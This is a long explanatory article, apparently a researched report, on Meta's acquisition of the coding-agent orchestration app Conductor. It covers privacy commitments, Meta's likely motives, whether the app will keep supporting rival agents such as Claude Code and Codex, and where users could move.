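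Employees had technical access to cloud customers' code, so those customers were relying on Conductor's rules and contracts to keep it private. That access does not mean employees read the code.

The notice follows data protection law in distinguishing a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on a customer's instructions. In the shop example, Conductor was the controller of the developer's name, email address and payment records. It was only a processor of the shop's code and the chat about gift cards, so it could not freely use them for other purposes. Payment companies such as Stripe held the card numbers, and Conductor did not keep them.

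Conductor was also the controller of limited data about how people used the app, such as which features they opened and when the app crashed. It had sometimes collected more. According to the release notes of 15 October, error reports "no longer include workspace environment variables or message text" when the automatic naming of a branch fails. Environment variables often contain passwords, so some earlier reports may have included passwords or parts of chats. The fault occurred in one narrow situation, and there is no sign that anyone misused the reports, but it shows that users cannot tell exactly what data a company holds from a description of what it intended to collect.

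In the June notice, Conductor also said it would not use customer data from the app to train its own AI models or those of its suppliers. That commitment did not cover providers that customers chose. When a developer used their own Claude account, the prompts went to Anthropic under the developer's agreement with Anthropic, and Conductor said it had no control over what such a provider did with them. The sale to Meta does not change that part of the arrangement.

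### What the promise leaves open

In the announcement of the sale, Conductor wrote that it had "never sold or trained on Conductor user data, and we still won't". This statement matches the June notice on training, and nothing in the release notes contradicts it.

The announcement is less clear about whom the promise binds. "We" could mean the ten people who signed it, the company they sold, or Meta. Since the promise appeared in an announcement about joining Meta, users could reasonably expect it to hold under the new owner. But Meta declined to comment beyond confirming the purchase, so the promise comes from Conductor alone.

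Meta could also end up with the data without it being "sold", and so without Conductor breaking its promise, because a buyer that takes over a company normally gets control of its records without buying them separately. In June, Conductor had listed "business transactions and reorganizations" among its possible uses of personal data. That list covered data that Conductor controlled, such as account details. Separate contracts covered customers' code, and what happened to those contracts depends on whether Meta bought the whole company or only parts of it, which neither side has disclosed.

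Data also has uses other than training models. Under the June notice, Conductor could study how people used its products and create aggregated or anonymous data for purposes outside the notice. Meta's product designers could learn from such records, for example, how many agents people run at once or which features they ignore. A business that competes with Meta may worry more about access. If its code is in a cloud workspace, it may not want any Meta employee to be able to open it, even if the code is never used for training.

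Customers' protection also depends on what they signed. Conductor stated in June that its privacy notice was not a contract and created no legal rights beyond those the law already gave. A company with its own data agreement could point to specific terms, so it had more to rely on than someone who had only clicked through the sign-up screens. It would also have reason to check whether those terms allow a transfer to a new owner.

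Conductor had promised to delete all user data when the app shut down in early 2027, starting with cloud data on 20 November. It has since cancelled the shutdown, so neither date applies, and former users who were waiting for the deletion would have to ask for it.

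## Why did Meta buy Conductor?

Meta has not said why it bought Conductor. Unnamed people told Axios that Conductor's speed and its focus on developers would help Meta build its next coding products. Holtz wrote only that the team was planning "the next interface".

Both accounts call for some caution. The people who spoke to Axios may work for either company, and both companies want the deal to look sensible. They also described a benefit of the purchase, which may not be why Meta made it. Holtz's phrase is older than the deal. Conductor wrote in its March funding announcement that people would need "new interfaces" to manage teams of AI agents, and its Y Combinator profile gives its aim as building "the human interface to AI organizations". The phrase is therefore better evidence of the founders' goals than of Meta's reasons for buying the company.

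The remark about speed is easier to check, and if it refers to the team's pace of work, the release history supports it. With a staff of roughly ten, Conductor released five numbered versions between 2 October and 9 November 2026, or about one every ten days. Those releases included the iPhone app and remote control of a Mac. They also fixed many faults, some of which the team had recently introduced. One fix was for a memory leak that grew with every agent turn until the user restarted the app.

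### Meta's position in coding

Meta came late to coding agents and was paying rivals to use theirs. In August 2026 The Information, a technology news site, described an internal memo by Maher Saba, a Meta vice president in charge of applied AI engineering. In July he had asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, Meta's in-house coding agent. When the model made a mistake, they were encouraged to submit a correction. Saba said this work had improved the coding ability of Muse Spark 1.1, then Meta's latest model, and he planned to use the corrections to train a successor known internally as "Watermelon".

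According to an anonymous repost of The Information's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, Meta had spent billions of dollars that year on outside coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex and wanted to depend on them less. The repost puts MetaCode's use inside the company at about 7,000 weekly users. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors on the second-quarter earnings call that Meta had "more coding and productivity tools on our roadmap". The repost's opening matches the published article, which suggests that the rest is genuine but does not prove it.

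Meta launched one such tool, Muse Code, the same month. The names and timing suggest that it grew out of MetaCode, but the two could be separate programs. IT-Online describes Muse Code as a terminal agent that runs on the model Muse Spark 1.2 and has several background agents that stay active for the whole session. In many harnesses, a main agent starts a helper for one job, and the next helper has to read the same files again. Muse Code's background agents keep what they have learned and decide when to report to the main agent. This should save time on a large project, though in Li and colleagues' tests of other harnesses, helpers often made tasks slower.

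Few people outside Meta seem to have been using Muse Code by the time of the Conductor deal. Amplifying's *Muse Code*, a page in an index of coding agents, counted 568 pieces of work on public GitHub pages that named Muse Code as their author as of 12 October, which ranked it 29th in the index. The count misses private projects and work that does not name the agent, so it cannot show how many users Muse Code had, but it is low for a product from a company of Meta's size.

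Dina attributes the figure of more than 10 million users to Meta's Muse assistant, a separate product from Muse Code, and this is almost certainly right. KIberblick reported that Muse Code was said to have that many users, but there would then be only one visible piece of public work for every 17,600 of them.

Meta's models were behind its rivals' as well. In August, The Information described the company as racing to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. According to the report, those two companies' coding products were so popular that they had become hard to displace, and better open-source models were adding to the pressure on Meta to build its own. Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October and Muse Spark Open on 15 October. These models came out after the August report, so Meta may have narrowed the gap by the time it bought Conductor.

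Conductor had never trained a model, so it could not close this gap. But it could help Meta with the other things a coding product needs: people to design it, an interface, and developers who use it.

### Hiring the team

Under the plan of 4 November, Meta appeared to be buying Conductor for its staff. The whole team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, and both the cloud service and the Mac app would close. Meta is unlikely to have bought the company for its revenue, given the refunds to subscribers. The Mac app was free, and the cloud service had been open to the public for only three months.

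If Meta bought Conductor for its people, it wanted what they knew rather than more programmers. News Central's *Meta Joins AI Coding Race* put the staff of Meta Superintelligence Labs at just under 3,000 after a round of layoffs, so Conductor's team of ten would add about one person for every 300. The team had spent more than a year watching developers run several agents at once, and had learned what goes wrong, from missing `.env` files to agents that wait unnoticed for an answer.

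Meta had hired the team of another agent startup, Dreamer, on different terms. Dreamer let people build AI agents by describing them in ordinary language, for jobs such as managing email or planning a trip. The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions* reports that Dreamer's test version was about a month old and had thousands of users when the team left for Meta in March 2026. The founders had shown it to Zuckerberg and to Nat Friedman, the executive whom Holtz later named as a new colleague.

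Meta's deal with Dreamer meant it could get the team and permission to use its work without taking over the company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Dreamer remained a separate legal entity and gave Meta a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so Dreamer could still license it to others. One person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Dreamer's backers would receive more than they had invested.

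| Startup | What it made | Reported terms | Plan for the company or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | An agent that carries out general tasks by itself | Purchase for a reported $2 billion | Meta would continue to serve its customers |
| Dreamer | A tool for building personal agents | Team hired, technology licensed, backers repaid with a profit | The company would remain a separate legal entity |
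| Conductor | An app for running several coding agents | Purchase, price not disclosed | Closure, which Conductor later cancelled |

Manus was a much larger deal, and it already had paying customers, so Meta was buying a working business as well as a team. Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) described the purchase as part of an aggressive push to improve the AI on Meta's platforms. The deal still needed government approval when Meta announced it, and the company's Chinese origins made approval uncertain. Manus is a poor guide to how Meta treats the products it buys, because what happened to it after the announcement depended on regulators as well as Meta.

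Meta's purchase of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is an even looser comparison. Moltbook let agents post messages to each other, while Conductor helped people supervise agents as they worked. The Moltbook purchase shows that Meta was interested in agents generally, but it explains little about why Meta wanted a tool for programmers.

Dreamer is the closest precedent, and it counts slightly against the idea that Meta wanted only Conductor's staff. A similar arrangement would have been enough for that, but Meta bought the company instead. That may only be because investors preferred a simple sale, or because the lawyers found it easier to buy a ten-person company than to license its code. The terms also don't show how much of the price was for the staff, because Meta could have paid for them through the purchase price, through salaries and shares, or both.

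The explanation with the most direct support is still that Meta wanted to hire Conductor's team. The only firm commitment on 4 November was that the team would join Meta, and the remark to Axios about speed is best read as praise for the team. The later decision to keep Conductor open weakens this explanation but doesn't refute it, since a company can buy a startup for its staff and later find a use for its product.

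### A window for managing agents

Muse Code already coordinated several agents, but only within one session. In the shop example, a developer could ask it to add gift cards, and its background agents might study the payment code while the main agent wrote the page. If the developer also wanted to fix the basket and let customers save products for later, they would probably have two more terminals to watch, and Conductor was built to manage separate sessions like these in parallel.

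The two products fit together well, and Conductor's staff have kept developing the app at Meta and have added Muse Code to it. This supports the idea that Meta wanted the interface, since maintaining the app would have been a distraction if Meta had wanted the team for unrelated work.

The main objection is that Meta could have built such an interface itself. Holtz wrote Conductor's first prototype in a few days, Anthropic had added worktrees to its own desktop app without buying a company, and a small group of researchers, Long and colleagues, built ParallelPilot. Meta has far more programmers than any of these teams needed. A list of tasks with a diff beside each one is also easy to copy, because anyone who uses the app can see how it works.

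Much of what made Conductor useful was less visible work, such as restarting a sleeping cloud machine without losing a message and keeping the app working as Anthropic and OpenAI changed their agents every few days. The 23 October release alone updated all four bundled or managed agents. Meta could have learned to do this too, but it was already behind. Buying Conductor makes sense as a way to save perhaps a year of work, though nobody outside Meta can tell how long it would have needed.

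This explanation therefore overlaps with hiring as a motive. Without the team to maintain it, the code would have begun to break with the next version of Claude Code or Codex, and the team would have had to start again if Meta had hired them without buying the code.

In his interview on Mastra's show, Holtz described a problem that a company with its own models could handle better. He said the team had first discussed moving agents to the cloud in December but hesitated because they "weren't sure how long the models were going to run for". If a model works for five minutes, the app can simply show its progress in a window, but if it works overnight, the app has to give it somewhere to run and provide a good summary in the morning. An independent startup has to guess which kind of model is coming next. At Meta, the team can ask the people training the model, or ask them to train it for a particular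 way of working.

It is less clear who the next interface is for. Conductor's users were programmers, and the people who spoke to Axios referred to coding products. But Zuckerberg also mentioned productivity tools to investors, and Dreamer's co-founder said that he, Zuckerberg and Friedman all wanted billions of people to be able to build software for their own needs. A simpler version of Conductor might let the shop's owner, who cannot program, give three agents three jobs and approve the results. The owner would need a different way to review the work, because they could check whether the basket shows the right number but could not read the diff. When asked about its plans, Conductor said "We can't share much yet", and Meta has not announced such a product.

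### Reaching developers

Dina reports that Axios called developers the most important power users of AI, and Meta had reason to want more of them. Muse Code was barely visible on GitHub, while Conductor's homepage advertised that more than 100,000 "builders" trusted it. Even if only a tenth of them were active, that would be more than 10,000 people already comfortable with coding agents and willing to try new ones.

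Meta could use Conductor to introduce its agent to these people. According to the app's FAQ, Conductor now comes with its own copy of Muse Code, as it does with Claude Code and Codex, so the shop's developer no longer has to find and install it. They can sign in with a Muse Code account or a Meta API key, choose Muse Code for a new chat, and compare its diff with one from Codex. This makes Muse Code easy to try, but the developer will go back to Codex if Muse Code's work is worse.

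The original timetable is hard to reconcile with a plan to win developers. On the day of the announcement, Conductor stopped new users from signing up or downloading the app. Its cloud service was due to close on 20 November, and the replacement would not arrive until early 2027, so cloud users would have had a gap of at least six weeks in which to find another tool. They were the customers most likely to pay for a coding product, and many worked in teams that would not want to switch tools twice.

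The timetable was easier for people who used only the Mac app. They could keep using it until early 2027, with new models and the paid features for free, and Holtz promised them "something new" at about the time the old app was due to wind down. Meta may have hoped to move them straight to its own product. The planned closure is therefore strong evidence that Meta didn't buy Conductor to expand Conductor's existing business, and fairly strong evidence that it didn't buy it for the cloud customers. It is weaker evidence that Meta didn't want to keep an audience for the next product.

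Conductor's decision to stay open is weak evidence of why Meta agreed to the acquisition, because it was made after the sale. The reversal may also have had little to do with the value of the users. Meta or the Conductor team may have concluded that the users were worth more than they had thought, but they may instead have found that the new product would take longer than expected, or that closing the service caused too much anger for too little benefit.

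Every $100 million that Meta paid would come to $1,000 for each of the 100,000 users, or $10,000 for each active user if only a tenth were active. Meta could instead have given developers many months of Muse Code free. Unless the price was low, buying Conductor for its users alone would have been expensive, though the users may have made the team and the app more attractive.

### Meta's own programmers

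Dozens of Meta engineers were already using Conductor in March, according to the startup. This probably helped the deal, because people inside Meta could vouch for the product, but it does not show that Meta depended on Conductor. If "dozens" meant 50, that was less than 1% of the number of people who used MetaCode each week in the summer.

Meta also didn't have to buy the company to let more of its staff use a free app. Ownership would matter if Meta wanted to adapt Conductor to its own systems, but that might take a lot of work. Conductor relies on Git worktrees, and its cloud service accepted only repositories on GitHub. Meta keeps most of its code in one enormous repository, which it manages with its own version-control program, Sapling. The Meta engineers who used Conductor may have been working on the company's public projects, many of which are on GitHub.

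Saving money is a better reason for Meta to want control of the tools its engineers use. If Meta spent $2 billion a year on outside coding tools, the least that "billions" can mean, moving a tenth of that work to its own models would cut the bill by $200 million. Meta would still have to pay for the computers that run its models, so it would save less than that. Conductor could help with the move by letting engineers try Muse Code on one task and leave a harder one to Claude Code, all in the same window.

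On its own, however, Conductor makes it easier to spend more on AI models. An engineer who goes from one agent to four will use more of the underlying model, and if that model is Claude, Meta pays Anthropic more. The saving depends on Muse Code being good enough to replace the other agents. If engineers have to redo its work, the added cost in salaries can easily exceed the saving in fees.

Meta would have welcomed better tools for its own staff, but that is unlikely to be the main reason it bought Conductor. Neither Holtz nor Axios's sources mentioned internal use. The sources talked about products for other developers, which would require the team to work on more than an internal tool.

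### Coding work as training material

Saba's memo shows why Meta might value a coding tool even if the tool made no money. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make the shop's menu count items, but the agent writes code that still counts products. The engineer corrects the line and submits the fix. Meta now has the request, the failed attempt and a working version, and can use all three in post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. If each of MetaCode's 7,000 weekly users supplied one such example a week, Meta would collect about 364,000 a year.

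Conductor could produce similar examples as developers work. Its users comment on lines of a diff, ask for changes, and then merge the result or archive the workspace. If a developer gives the same task to Muse Code and Claude Code and merges only Claude Code's version, that choice is a useful judgement on both. Meta would learn where its own agent fell short without having to survey developers.

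The evidence that Meta bought Conductor for the records it already had is weak. Conductor had promised not to train on user data, and it planned to start deleting the data it held from its cloud service within 16 days of the announcement. Meta would have had good reason to keep that data if it wanted it for training.

Meta could still use Conductor to gather new examples from its own engineers, whose work already belongs to Meta. Running several agents would produce more examples, up to a point. In the earlier illustration, a developer could judge five times as many results with five agents as with one, but adding more agents after that would not raise the number. Engineers under pressure to keep up might also approve work they had barely read, and Meta would then train its model on their mistakes.

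The product that Holtz has promised for early 2027 could also collect examples from outside users, if they agree. Conductor's promise covers "Conductor user data", so it might not apply to a new Meta product with a different name and a new privacy policy.

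## Can a tool owned by one AI company keep running its rivals' agents?

Conductor has kept running rivals' agents so far. In early December 2026, a month after Meta confirmed the purchase, the app still supported Claude Code and Codex and had added agents from Google and Meta. But Meta has not said whether the product that Holtz promised for early 2027 will run its rivals' agents. At least one other coding tool lost most of its access to a rival's models over a sale that never went through.

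### What made Conductor neutral

Before the sale, Conductor had no model of its own to promote. Users paid the agents' makers through their own accounts, so the startup earned the same whether a developer used Claude Code or Codex. It also had a reason to support both, because a developer who wanted to try a new agent might otherwise have left the app.

The range of agents grew slowly. Conductor started with Claude Code in July 2025 and added OpenAI's GPT-5 model that August, but it did not support OpenAI's own harness until the end of October. The dates before the sale come from Conductor's list of releases:

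| Agent | Owner | When Conductor added it | How users get the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | July 2025 | Comes with the app |
| Codex | OpenAI | 31 October 2025 | Comes with the app |
| Cursor Agent | SpaceX, since 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Runs through Cursor's own online service |
| OpenCode | Open-source project | 23 June 2026 | Conductor supplies and manages it |
| Muse Code | Meta | After 9 November 2026 | Comes with the app |
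| Antigravity | Google | After 9 November 2026 | User installs it from the app's settings |

Conductor has never offered the same features for every agent. Codex users could switch on a plan mode, in which the agent proposes its steps before it edits anything, and could return to earlier checkpoints. OpenCode had neither feature, according to Conductor's *OpenCode*, which dates from before the sale. Cursor Agent still lacks plan mode. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that Meta is holding back a competitor, since some agents already had fewer features before the sale.

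### How a tool stops being neutral

An owner can favour its own agent without removing any others. Meta could make Muse Code the default for new chats, offer it free for a few months, or give it new features first. It could also spend less time on the other agents, and users might mistake the resulting faults for ordinary bugs.

Conductor needed this upkeep when it added GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026, because the model failed for people who had signed in to Codex with ChatGPT. A later patch fixed the fault and updated Codex. If an owner took a month to release such a patch, Codex would look unreliable even if the owner had not decided to drop it.

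According to Conductor's *Claude Code* and *Codex*, users can run their own installation of either agent instead of the copy in the app. A developer could therefore update the agent without waiting for Meta, but the new version might not work properly with the app.

Conductor's neutrality can also end because a rival withdraws. If OpenAI no longer wanted its models in a Meta product, it could end the partnership that lets people sign in with ChatGPT, or refuse requests that come through Conductor's chats. The shop's developer could still open a terminal in the `osaka` workspace and type `codex` to run OpenAI's agent. They would lose Conductor's chat window for that agent but keep the branch, the folder and the diff. To stop this as well, OpenAI would have to block a paying customer from using Codex.

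The agents differ in how easily their owners could withdraw them. Codex is open-source software, so OpenAI can't take back the program, although it controls the models behind it. Claude Code is not open source, and Anthropic could object to Conductor distributing it. According to Conductor's *Cursor*, Cursor chats run entirely through Cursor's own service, so SpaceX could end them by refusing the requests.

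A model's maker can also discourage outside tools through its prices. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked OpenCode from using Claude subscriptions, which often cost heavy users much less than paying for each request. Conductor's later instructions for OpenCode list ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot among the ways to pay, but not a Claude subscription. According to PulseAugur, an automated tracker of AI news, Anthropic planned to give subscribers a separate monthly allowance for automation and third-party agents from 15 June. If Anthropic applied that allowance to Conductor, Claude Code would still work there but might cost more than in Anthropic's own app.

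Meta could give Anthropic a stronger reason to act by training on Claude's work. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI models. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for what it called a violation of its terms. Anthropic could make a similar complaint if the new Meta product collected cases in which developers preferred Claude Code's diff to Muse Code's, and Meta trained Muse on them. Conductor has promised not to train on its users' data, which makes this less likely with the current app.

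### Agent support since the sale

The release notes for the first days after the sale show no sign of favouritism. On 4 November, the day the sale was announced, Conductor added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. On 9 November it added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, fixed a bug that could lose messages sent while a Codex chat was starting, and updated both companies' harnesses. Codex had moved from version 0.164.0 to 0.166.0 since 23 October.

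These updates are only modest evidence of Meta's intentions. The team may have been keeping its promise to add new models until the planned closure, and Meta loses little by supporting a competitor in an app that is about to close.

Conductor added Muse Code, Meta's agent, later. The notes for 9 November don't mention it, but it was in Conductor's FAQ by early December. Muse Code has one clear advantage over Google's Antigravity, because it comes with the app, while users have to install Antigravity from the settings. That may be for convenience, since Conductor's staff can now ask Muse Code's developers for help directly. Claude Code and Codex also come with the app, so Muse Code doesn't have this advantage over its two main rivals.

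Adding Antigravity is better evidence of openness than keeping Claude Code, because Conductor's users already relied on Claude Code and would have noticed its removal. Nobody could have missed Antigravity, a Google product that the app had never offered, but Meta's new staff spent time connecting it anyway. Conductor's current description places all six harnesses side by side beneath the app and lists Meta's Muse models among Claude, GPT and Gemini.

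Parts of the FAQ are out of date, so it is not a fully reliable source. It still describes Conductor as a small, seed-funded team, which stopped being true in March. The entries on Muse Code and Antigravity must be recent, but those on other agents could predate changes to the app.

Almost nothing is known about the product due in early 2027. Conductor told users in its announcement that if they liked the app, they would like what came next. Many of them liked being able to choose between agents, but that is not a promise that the new product will let them. Meta could also drop the separate product now that Conductor is staying open.

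### What happened to other coding tools

The clearest case of a rival withdrawing its models involves Windsurf, a code editor that offered models from several companies. In spring 2025, news organizations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models in May, it did not give Windsurf direct access to them. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic was also cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of the older Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice.

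Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to save it for customers it expected to keep. Both reasons could be true, but a shortage alone would not explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access in particular.

OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July 2025. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought what remained. Cognition announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models. Windsurf's users had lost Claude for several weeks because of the proposed sale to OpenAI, and regained it once the buyer was no longer one of Anthropic's main competitors.

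Conductor is less vulnerable to losing Claude than Windsurf was. Windsurf bought access to Claude from Anthropic and included it in its own subscriptions, so Anthropic could cut off all those users by ending one arrangement. People who supplied their own Anthropic key could still use Claude 4 in Windsurf, and Conductor has always worked this way. When someone runs Claude Code in Conductor, Anthropic sells Claude to that person, not to Meta.

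Cursor is a closer precedent for what Meta might do as an owner. Before its sale, the editor offered Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models alongside its own model, Composer. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models through its merger with xAI, bought Cursor in 2026 and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). Naming the whole tool after Grok clearly favours that model family, but the name doesn't show whether the tool still offers Claude and GPT.

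Conductor lets users chat with Cursor's agent. In July 2026, it added a model listed as "Cursor Grok 4.5" and an Auto setting to these chats, and its later instructions mention Composer. A user who picks Cursor therefore depends on both Meta, which owns the app, and SpaceX, which owns the agent, and either company could end the arrangement.

In June 2026, OpenAI announced a plan to buy Ona, which was known as Gitpod until 2025. Like Conductor Cloud, Ona supplies cloud environments in which developers and agents can work. Its own agent had worked with Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI would have an obvious reason to prefer its own agent, Codex, but a company that rents out computers can earn money whichever agent its customers use. It is unclear which models Ona will offer under OpenAI.

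OpenAI announced its plan to buy Pierre Computer Company on 4 November, the same day as the Conductor deal. Pierre offers no choice of models. According to KIberblick, it makes Code Storage, a service that stores code and its history, and open-source components for navigating projects, displaying diffs and colouring code for readability. Codex already uses two of the components. Regulators still have to approve the purchase, and neither company has given a price.

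Conductor also used Pierre's work. The title of its 17 February 2026 release includes "Pierre Diffs", which suggests that the app adopted Pierre's way of displaying changes. If it still uses the component, Meta's developers read their diffs with software from a company that OpenAI is about to own. OpenAI plans to keep Pierre's open-source projects open, and Conductor could keep using the version it has even if that changed. The plan does not appear to cover Code Storage, which OpenAI could close to competitors because it runs on Pierre's machines.

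OpenAI also wants Pierre's help with Pando, its version-control system for agents and people working in parallel. If Codex came to depend on Pando for some of its features, tools built around Git worktrees might not be able to offer them. Codex would still be available in Conductor, but it would work better in OpenAI's own app. This is a guess, because OpenAI has said little about Pando.

| Tool | Buyer | Models before | Models after |
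|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | OpenAI, reported in spring 2025 but never completed | GPT, Claude, Gemini and Windsurf's own | Lost most direct access to Claude in June 2025, regained it in July under Cognition |
| Cursor | SpaceX, 2026 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Composer | Composer and Grok remain, others unclear |
| Ona | OpenAI, announced in June 2026 | Claude for its own agent | Unclear |
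| Pierre | OpenAI, announced on 4 November 2026 | None, since it makes tools for storing and displaying code | Not applicable |
| Conductor | Meta, confirmed on 4 November 2026 | Claude, GPT, Composer, Grok and models available through OpenCode | The same families, plus Muse and Gemini through their makers' own agents |

### Do developers force owners to stay open?

The argument for keeping Conductor open to rivals' agents is that developers can easily leave. If Meta removed Codex tomorrow, the shop's developer could run it in another tool that afternoon, with the same worktree and account. Preferences also change quickly. In less than three weeks in the autumn of 2026, Conductor added new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An app limited to one company's models would have looked out of date each time the other moved ahead.

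Large companies have offered competitors' models in their own coding tools before. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had invested billions in OpenAI, but in October 2024 GitHub announced that its Copilot assistant would offer Claude and Gemini as well as OpenAI's models. When Google launched Antigravity in November 2025, users could choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 or one of OpenAI's open models instead of Gemini. Both companies evidently would rather keep a developer who used a competitor's model than lose that developer.

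Meta has an even better reason to keep Conductor open to rival agents at the moment, because so few people use Muse Code. If Conductor ran only Muse Code, it would lose most of its users, and Meta would lose the chance to persuade them to try its agent. Meta also needs Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools for its own engineers, and a dispute over Conductor could affect those contracts. Neither supplier would want to lose a customer as large as Meta.

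On the other hand, the success of Claude Code and Codex suggests that many developers don't need one tool to offer everything. Anthropic and OpenAI each built their harness mainly for their own models, and both are popular anyway. Some developers do want several agents, but they can install both tools and don't necessarily need to run them in the same window.

In Xu and colleagues' study of merge conflicts, only about one in six pairs of pull requests came from two different agents. The pairs came from public repositories, not Conductor, whose users were probably keener than most to try several agents. Still, if most projects use one agent at a time, a tool's owner could drop its rivals' agents and keep many of its customers.

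Supporting rivals' agents also takes staff time. Whenever Anthropic changes Claude Code, someone at Meta has to test it in Conductor and fix whatever broke, while the developer's subscription goes to Anthropic. That work is worthwhile for Meta only if the developer later switches to Muse Code. If Muse Code becomes good enough to attract developers by itself, Meta will no longer need rivals' agents to bring them in.

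Developer demand therefore seems to give an owner the strongest reason to support rivals' agents when its own agent is behind, as Meta's is in late 2026. Conductor will probably keep running Claude Code and Codex while that remains true, provided Anthropic and OpenAI allow it. The Windsurf case shows that an owner may not be able to decide this alone. OpenAI had not completed its purchase of Windsurf, so it had no chance to show whether it would keep Claude in the editor.

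### What a Conductor user could move to

Users no longer have to leave by a fixed date, but some may not want to depend on Meta. On 9 November, when Conductor was still due to close, GitKraken promoted its post to Conductor users with the headline "Your Parallel Agents, After Conductor". GitKraken sells a desktop program for Git and an add-on for code editors, including Cursor and Windsurf, so its business, like Conductor's, depends on other companies' products.

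The main alternatives differ most in how many agents they run and who controls them:

| Option | Agents | Platform | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's desktop app | Claude Code | Mac and Windows | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Codex app | Codex | Mac and Windows | OpenAI |
| Git worktrees by hand | Any agent that runs in a terminal | Mac, Windows and Linux | The user, with open-source Git |
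| T3 Code | Codex, Claude Code and others | Mac, Windows and Linux | Ping, a small software company, with open-source code |
| Bernstein | Several makers' terminal agents | Command line | Open-source project |

The labs' own apps are the easiest choice for someone who uses only one agent. Both can give each task its own worktree, and new models will usually work there first. But they don't show competing agents' diffs in one window. Someone who uses both companies' agents would need both apps, and neither would warn them if the two agents changed the same line.

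Running parallel agents by hand gives developers the widest choice of agents, and no company can take that option away. A developer who has written setup scripts for Conductor has already done much of the work. The shop's script would only need a real folder in place of `CONDUCTOR_ROOT_PATH` and a free port in place of `CONDUCTOR_PORT`. The notifications and the review screen are harder to replace, and they matter more with six agents than with two.

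Old conversations may also survive a move away from Conductor. According to Conductor, Claude Code and Codex keep their own files in `.claude` and `.codex` in the user's home directory. A developer who starts Claude Code in the same worktree should therefore be able to find and resume an earlier session without opening Conductor. People moving to a new Mac have to keep the same folder paths, so it would be wise not to rename the worktrees before resuming a session.

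T3 Code is the closest of these to Conductor, with a graphical window for agents from different companies. Its makers say that if the project ever goes in the wrong direction, users should have "everything you need to fork", that is, to copy the code and develop their own version. Some people have already done so. One such version, A2 Code, can be installed next to the original and saves a finished conversation as a text file, with the agent's messages and the commands it ran in order. The file leaves out unfinished steps and plans that the agent never carried out. A developer could give it to a second agent to continue the first one's work.

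Bernstein suits people who want to supervise less, since it divides up a goal and merges the results by itself. The shop's developer would have to rely on it to detect that the basket fix and the save-for-later feature both needed `basketCount`. A developer who liked making those decisions in Conductor may find Bernstein a bigger change than switching from Claude Code to Codex.

Conductor's users found out on 4 November that a tool's independence can be temporary. An open-source licence protects users better than an independent owner does, because a buyer cannot withdraw code that people already have. But someone must update that code as the agents change, and an orchestrator without active maintainers could stop working within weeks. Before moving a team to a small project, it makes sense to check the date of its latest release and whether it supports the current versions of the team's agents.
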